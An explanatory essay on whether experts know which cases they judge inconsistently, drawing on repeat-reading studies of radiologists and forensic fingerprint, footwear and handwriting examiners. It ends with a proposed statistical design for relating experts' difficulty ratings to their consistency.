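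Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text, or from different views of how much detail a critique needs. Others came from carelessness, as when raters misjudged at a glance what share of a critique's claims was correct. The main rater, Emery Cooper, rechecked most of her scores before the discussion, and their average distance from the group's final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The group's scores included her own final scores, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it was. Even so, an expert's first answer can contain many errors that she would correct on a second look. Scoring experts on their first answers would count those errors as a lack of skill.

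Three large disagreements survived the discussion. One was over a critique of a text which argues that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, to argue that both are equally unfree to walk. All four raters gave it 1.00 for attacking a central claim, but they scored its strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. They differed over how convincing they found the comparison, and no test of consistency can show who was right.

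The raters were told to change a score only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. But people who work on the same project can persuade one another of the same mistake, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. An update, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), reports that the collection has grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers expect even a model with ideal judgement to score only about 85 out of 100 against them. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, and there are only 679 more ratings than arguments, so more than half the arguments have a single rater. For those, the answer key is one person's opinion, and there is no second rating to compare it with.

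## Experts' difficulty ratings set against their consistency

When a task has no answer key, researchers can at best use the least consistent experts as a stand-in for the worst ones. To find out whether these experts think the task is easy, researchers have to ask experts to judge some cases twice and rate how hard each case is.

Comparing experts' difficulty ratings with their consistency can show whether an expert knows which cases she is likely to judge differently next time. It can also show whether the least consistent experts rate the task as easy. There is good evidence on the first question but almost none on the second, and an answer to the first does not settle the second.

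### Shaky cases and shaky experts

Suppose two more heart specialists, Fischer and Graf, each read 20 clear files and 20 murky ones, then reread them all three months later.

| | Difficulty rating, clear files (out of 10) | Diagnoses changed, clear files | Difficulty rating, murky files (out of 10) | Diagnoses changed, murky files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer | 4 | 1 of 20 | 7 | 3 of 20 |
| Graf | 2 | 4 of 20 | 4 | 8 of 20 |

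Both specialists can tell which files they are less consistent on, because each gives higher difficulty ratings to the files on which they change their diagnosis more often. But Graf changes three times as many diagnoses as Fischer and still rates the work as easier. If he had given the files ratings of 6 and 9 instead, he would have identified his less consistent files just as well, and he would have rated the work as harder than Fischer does.

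Pooling the specialists' ratings does not solve the problem. If a researcher counts a rating of 5 or more as "difficult", only Fischer's murky files qualify, and she changed 15% of those diagnoses. The other 60 readings count as "easy", and the specialists changed 13 of them, or 22%. In the pooled figures, experts appear to change their minds more often on cases they call easy, although each specialist does the opposite.

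### Doctors who read the same images twice

The clearest evidence that experts know their shaky cases comes from researchers who re-analysed two sets of medical diagnoses. They started from the self-consistency model, which the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 2012. In this model, an expert who looks at a case notices a handful of cues, each of which points to one of two answers, and chooses the answer that most of the cues favour. When she sees the case again, she notices a fresh handful and may choose differently. If P is her chance of choosing the right answer, then

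chance of a changed answer = 2 × P × (1 − P)

Her confidence depends on *s*, the share of the cues that favour her answer:

confidence = 1 − √(*s* × (1 − *s*))

Confidence is 1 if all the cues agree and close to 0.5 if they are almost evenly split. The model implies the following for an expert who notices five cues each time.

| Chance that each cue points to the right answer | Chance of a right answer | Chance of a changed answer | Average confidence |
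|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 2% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 84% | 27% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.57 |
| 30% | 16% | 27% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.83 |

The bottom two rows describe misleading cases, in which most cues point the wrong way. An expert is as confident and consistent on the most misleading cases as on the clearest ones. In this model, confidence indicates whether an expert will repeat an answer, but not whether the answer is right.

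The researchers tested the model on mammograms and on X-rays of the lower back. In the mammogram data, 102 radiologists decided whether each woman needed more tests and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Three to nine months later, they judged a new set that included 46 or 58 of the same mammograms, without knowing that any were repeats. The typical radiologist changed 21% of her decisions. In the X-ray data, 13 chiropractors and radiologists read 300 images twice, three months apart, and rated their confidence as low or high. They typically changed 13% of their diagnoses.

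In both data sets, doctors were less confident about the images on which their colleagues disagreed, and more likely to change their minds about them later, even though they did not know how anyone else had judged them. With mammograms, this pattern held whether or not the majority was right. With X-rays, it was clear only for images that most doctors had read correctly, because there were few that most had misread. Doctors were also more likely to change diagnoses they had been less confident about.

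When a doctor's two diagnoses conflicted, choosing the one she had been more confident about gave better results than choosing at random, so her confidence was informative. But on images that most doctors misread, choosing by confidence was no better than keeping her first diagnosis.

These findings concern differences between cases. The model assumes that all experts notice the same number of cues and are equally likely to notice a good one, so no expert is less consistent than another. The researchers did find that how often diagnoses changed varied much more between images than between doctors. This suggests that much inconsistency comes from hard cases, which makes it harder to identify the least consistent experts.

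### Forensic examiners who rated difficulty

Confidence is only an indirect measure of how hard a case felt. Forensic examiners, who compare crime-scene traces with samples from known sources, have rated difficulty directly. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them so. Examiners could decide that the same finger had made both prints (an identification), that different fingers had (an exclusion), or that the prints did not contain enough information to tell. They also rated the difficulty of each comparison on a five-step scale from "obvious" to "very difficult".

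Examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions on randomly chosen pairs of prints from the same finger and 86% on pairs from different fingers. They were much less consistent, and agreed with colleagues much less often, on comparisons they had called difficult.

| Decision | Rated obvious, easy or medium | Rated difficult or very difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications that the same examiner repeated | 92% | 69% |
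| Identifications that another examiner also made | 85% | 55% |
| Exclusions that the same examiner repeated | 88% | 70% |
| Exclusions that another examiner also made | 77% | 50% |

As with the medical images, the examiners mostly changed their decisions on cases where experts disagreed. Examiners had all agreed about whether to identify the finger on 257 of the 389 matching pairs, and on the retest at least one examiner changed this decision on only 2 of those pairs. At least one examiner changed it on 44 of the other 132 pairs.

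These percentages pool the ratings of all 72 examiners, so they do not show whether the least consistent examiners gave the lowest difficulty ratings. An extreme version of that pattern is unlikely, though, because the gap between the columns is about 20 points. If the least consistent examiners had called nearly everything easy, their changed decisions would have counted as "easy" ones and narrowed the gap, as Graf's did. A milder tendency of the same kind could still exist.

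Ulery and colleagues found that difficulty ratings did not predict which errors examiners would repeat. The retest included 226 pairs on which an examiner had wrongly excluded the correct finger, and examiners made the same mistake again on 30% of them.

Hicklin, McVicker and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy, Reproducibility, and Repeatability of Forensic Footwear Examiner Decisions*, gave 84 footwear examiners up to 100 comparisons between a shoeprint and a known shoe. Those who finished saw ten of the comparisons twice, weeks or months apart. On a scale with eight options, they repeated the same conclusion 60% of the time and came within one step of it 79% of the time. As with fingerprints, examiners agreed with one another less often on comparisons they rated as more difficult. But examiners changed their own difficulty rating on 48% of the repeated comparisons.

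In one comparison, the print was in synthetic blood on a towel. Although the shoe had made the print, 20 of the 26 examiners concluded that it had not, and 18 of those 20 said the sizes differed. Most examiners called the comparison easy, as the self-consistency model predicts for a misleading case.

Handwriting examiners made the same kind of mistake. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, asked 86 examiners to judge whether pairs of documents had the same writer. In the most misleading comparison, the writers were twins. Examiners wrongly concluded 23 times, counting repeats, that one person had written both documents. They had rated the comparison easy or very easy in 19 of those cases, and difficult in none. Most of the wrong matches across the study also came from comparisons that the examiner had called easy.

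So experts have some idea of which cases they judge inconsistently, but not of which cases mislead them. An employer can reasonably ask for a second opinion when an expert says a case is difficult, but should not assume that she is right about the cases she calls easy.

### Do the least consistent experts call the task easy?

No published study appears to have compared each expert's difficulty ratings with that expert's consistency. Researchers who collected both kinds of data reported them by case or decision instead. Some theory and indirect evidence exist, but they support different conclusions.

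The self-consistency model gives a reason to expect the least consistent experts to find cases easy. Suppose experts differ in how many cues they notice, and each cue has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer.

| Cues noticed | Chance of a right answer | Chance of a changed answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 34% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 84% | 27% | 0.63 |
| 9 | 90% | 18% | 0.58 |

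An expert who notices fewer cues changes her mind more often but is surer each time. A few cues are more likely to agree by chance: three all point the same way in 37% of readings, and nine in only 4%. She is surer because she sees less conflicting evidence. This resembles the lack-of-insight explanation, because the expert's poor knowledge of the case also keeps her from recognising her uncertainty.

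However, the model assumes that an expert does not take into account how little she has looked at. A specialist who knows that she only skimmed a file may well be less confident, even if everything she noticed pointed the same way. The model may also be wrong to assume that all cues are equally informative, since one decisive cue can be better than nine weak ones.

The handwriting data offer some support for this prediction. Hicklin and colleagues compared 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training with 23 who had less formal training, had taught themselves or had testified as experts before they finished training. The less trained group gave a definite answer ("written" or "not written" by this person) in 60% of comparisons, and the better trained group in 35%. The less trained examiners also made more errors, and their conclusions more often differed by three or four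 steps on the five-point scale, both when the same examiner repeated a comparison and when different examiners judged the same one.

Definite answers are a rough sign that a comparison felt easy, since examiners gave them in 88% of the comparisons they rated as very easy and in 10% of those they rated as very difficult. But the less trained examiners may just have been more willing to give definite answers. An examiner who only answers "written" or "not written" moves four steps whenever she changes her mind, while a cautious colleague who wavers just as much may move only two, from "probably written" to "probably not written".

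A survey at the end of the same study points the other way. In it, 12% of examiners said the comparisons were easier than their normal work, 80% said they were similar and 8% said they were harder. Hicklin and colleagues then excluded examiners who had got at least 5% of their answers wrong on comparisons they had not rated as difficult. If those examiners had tended to find the test easy, the share who said "easier" should have fallen. It stayed at 12%, while the share who said "harder" fell to 6%. This is weak evidence, because examiners were comparing the test with their own work, and those whose everyday cases are hard may find an objectively difficult test easy.

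*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes two earlier studies of coherence, in which people estimated the probabilities of related events. People whose estimates contradicted one another more were no worse calibrated than the rest, which is not what we would expect if inconsistent judges were usually overconfident. In another comparison, people who called themselves snooker experts gave more coherent probabilities than people who called themselves novices. Both results count against the idea that inconsistent judges are especially confident. But coherence between different answers is not the same as giving the same answer twice, and a difference between experts and novices may not hold among experts.

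Another source is the noise audit, in which an organisation gives several professionals the same case and measures how far their answers differ. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an audit at an insurance company. Its executives expected two underwriters pricing the same customer to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. This error is close to underestimating the general difficulty of the work. However, the executives were guessing about their staff, not themselves, and the audit did not compare the guesses of consistent and inconsistent underwriters.

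### How chance and habit can hide the answer

Even a researcher with difficulty ratings and repeated judgements from the same experts could easily get the wrong answer, because chance affects consistency scores as much as it affects test scores. Suppose that an expert would repeat 90% of her judgements in the long run, and a researcher shows her 25 cases again, as in the fingerprint study. The standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is

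√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 25) = 0.06

or 6 percentage points. Real differences between experts may be no bigger than that. If one examiner would repeat 95% of her decisions in the long run and another 85%, the less consistent one will still score as well or better on 25 cases about one time in six.

The handwriting examiners had only ten repeated comparisons each and repeated 68% of their conclusions overall, so the standard error of one examiner's repeat rate is about 15 percentage points. Of the 47 examiners who completed all ten repeats, only one reached the same conclusion both times on every comparison. About one would be expected to do so by luck if all 47 had the same 68% chance of repeating each conclusion (0.68¹⁰ × 47 ≈ 1), so that examiner may not be unusually consistent.

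Chance would also weaken any correlation between consistency and difficulty ratings. Suppose experts' true rates of self-agreement average 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 25 repeated cases, the reliability of their scores is only about 0.42, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.19, even if the difficulty ratings contained no error. A researcher would need about 210 experts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

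Doctors seem to differ in consistency by more than chance would produce. The middle half of the radiologists changed between 14% and 28% of their decisions, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, whereas chance alone would produce less than 6. Among the 13 doctors who read X-rays, the real spread seems to be about 4 points.

Experts who judge different cases are hard to compare. An examiner who gets hard cases will change her mind more often and will rightly rate them as hard, so she will look like an inconsistent expert who finds the task difficult. This would count against the claim that inconsistent experts find the task easy.

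In the fingerprint study, the choice of cases made this problem worse. Ulery and colleagues wanted to know whether examiners repeat their mistakes, so they retested each examiner on up to five pairs for which that examiner had wrongly excluded the right finger. At the average rates, an examiner with five such pairs would repeat about 77% of her decisions, and one with none would repeat about 89%. That 12-point gap comes mostly from how the researchers chose the cases. Their method is a sensible way to study errors, but it means the 25 retests cannot fairly rank the examiners.

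The materials can differ even when everyone is supposed to get the same test. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a critique of forensic proficiency tests, cites a laboratory that bought two copies of a firearms test. The bullets in both copies were fired from the same guns, but only one copy's bullets had marks clear enough for a definite answer.

Experts also use words such as "easy" differently. One footwear examiner may call a comparison easy if it takes her ten minutes, and another only if she could do it at a glance. Examiners also have personal thresholds for their conclusions, which Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) use to explain part of the disagreement between fingerprint examiners. If an examiner's threshold for "easy" is unrelated to her skill, the difference adds noise and hides a real relationship between difficulty ratings and consistency. But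 if bold people tend both to call comparisons easy and to give definite answers, it could create a false relationship.

Experts who follow a crude rule are the most serious problem. Engel looks only for swollen ankles, so she will probably find the work easy, and she is perfectly consistent. In a study without an answer key, she would count as the best of the specialists, and her low difficulty ratings would seem to show that good experts find the task easy. A few people like her could cancel out a real tendency for inconsistent experts to call the task easy.

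Some real examiners resemble her. The handwriting examiner who made the most wrong matches, on 24% of the documents by different writers, rarely gave an answer such as "probably". When the researchers gave this examiner three of those comparisons again, the examiner repeated all three mistakes. Another examiner answered "no conclusion" in 71% of comparisons. Someone who did that every time would be perfectly consistent and never wrong.

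### A study that would settle the question

A better study would give every expert the same cases and repeat enough of them to measure each expert's consistency well. With 100 repeated cases, the standard error at 90% self-agreement falls from 6 percentage points to 3. On the same assumptions as before, a true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.26, and about 115 experts would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The repeats should come months later, mixed with new cases, so that experts do not recognise them.

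This would be hard to do in some professions. Footwear examiners had a year to complete 100 comparisons, and only 55 of the 84 finished. Firearms examiners have managed more. In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons*, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) report that 105 of them judged 5,700 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases twice, or about 54 each. Doctors who read images are probably the best candidates, since 13 of them have already read 300 X-rays twice.

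The experts should also vary widely in skill. Researchers can't ensure this by choosing them by reputation, which was a poor guide to accuracy in Burgman's workshops, or by credentials, which are also unreliable according to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022). It would be safer to include everyone from trainees to senior staff and use the repeated cases to see who is consistent.

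The researcher should then measure consistency on one half of the cases and take the difficulty ratings from the other half. Suppose a specialist has a passing doubt about a file, so she gives an unusual diagnosis and rates the file as hard. Three months later the doubt has gone and she changes her diagnosis. If the researcher uses the same file for both measures, that one doubt raises both her inconsistency and her difficulty rating, which would make inconsistent experts seem to find the task harder. With separate halves, the doubt can affect only one measure. The researcher can then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every case is used for both measures.

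Difficulty ratings need a common scale. Before they start, all the experts could see the same three reference files, along with how often earlier specialists had disagreed about each, and learn which rating each file should get. It would be even better to ask for guesses that the researcher can check:

- Out of 100 colleagues, how many would give the same diagnosis as you?
- How likely are you to give the same diagnosis if you see this file again in six months?

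A specialist who expects to repeat 95% of her diagnoses but repeats only 75% has overestimated her consistency by 20 percentage points, regardless of how consistent her colleagues expect to be.

Some files should have known answers, for example from a later examination of the patient, so that the researcher can identify experts like Engel. In some of these files, the obvious sign should be misleading. An expert who is consistent on all the files but does badly on those with known answers is probably following a bad rule, and the researcher should analyse such experts separately. The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency cannot replace known answers, because Engel gets a perfect score on it.

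Finally, the researcher should estimate the qualities of the cases and of the experts together. In its simplest form, the model would have two equations:

log-odds of repeating a judgement = steadiness of the expert − shakiness of the case

difficulty rating = the expert's usual level + her spread × shakiness of the case + noise

An expert's usual level is how high she rates difficulty in general, and her spread is how much her ratings rise from a steady case to a shaky one. An expert who can tell which of her cases are shaky has a spread well above zero. If the least steady experts call the task easy, low steadiness will go with a low usual level. These two results come from different parts of the model, so a researcher could find either one without the other.

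Statisticians already have most of the tools for this comparison. *Examiner variability in pattern evidence* (Luby, 2023) applies item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, to forensic examiners. These models estimate each examiner's proficiency and each item's difficulty together. *Studying Reproducibility and Repeatability for Pattern Evidence Comparisons* (Arora, Kaplan-Damary and Stern, 2022) presents a framework that also allows particular examiners to have trouble with particular samples. This matters because a specialist may be consistent on most files but inconsistent on one kind, such as those of patients with both heart and lung disease.

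A researcher could start with the mammogram data by checking whether the radiologists who changed the most decisions were also the most confident on average. With 102 radiologists, the check would have about a 70% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. But all the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so a radiologist who never asked anyone to come back would look perfectly consistent and accurate, and would probably find the work easy.
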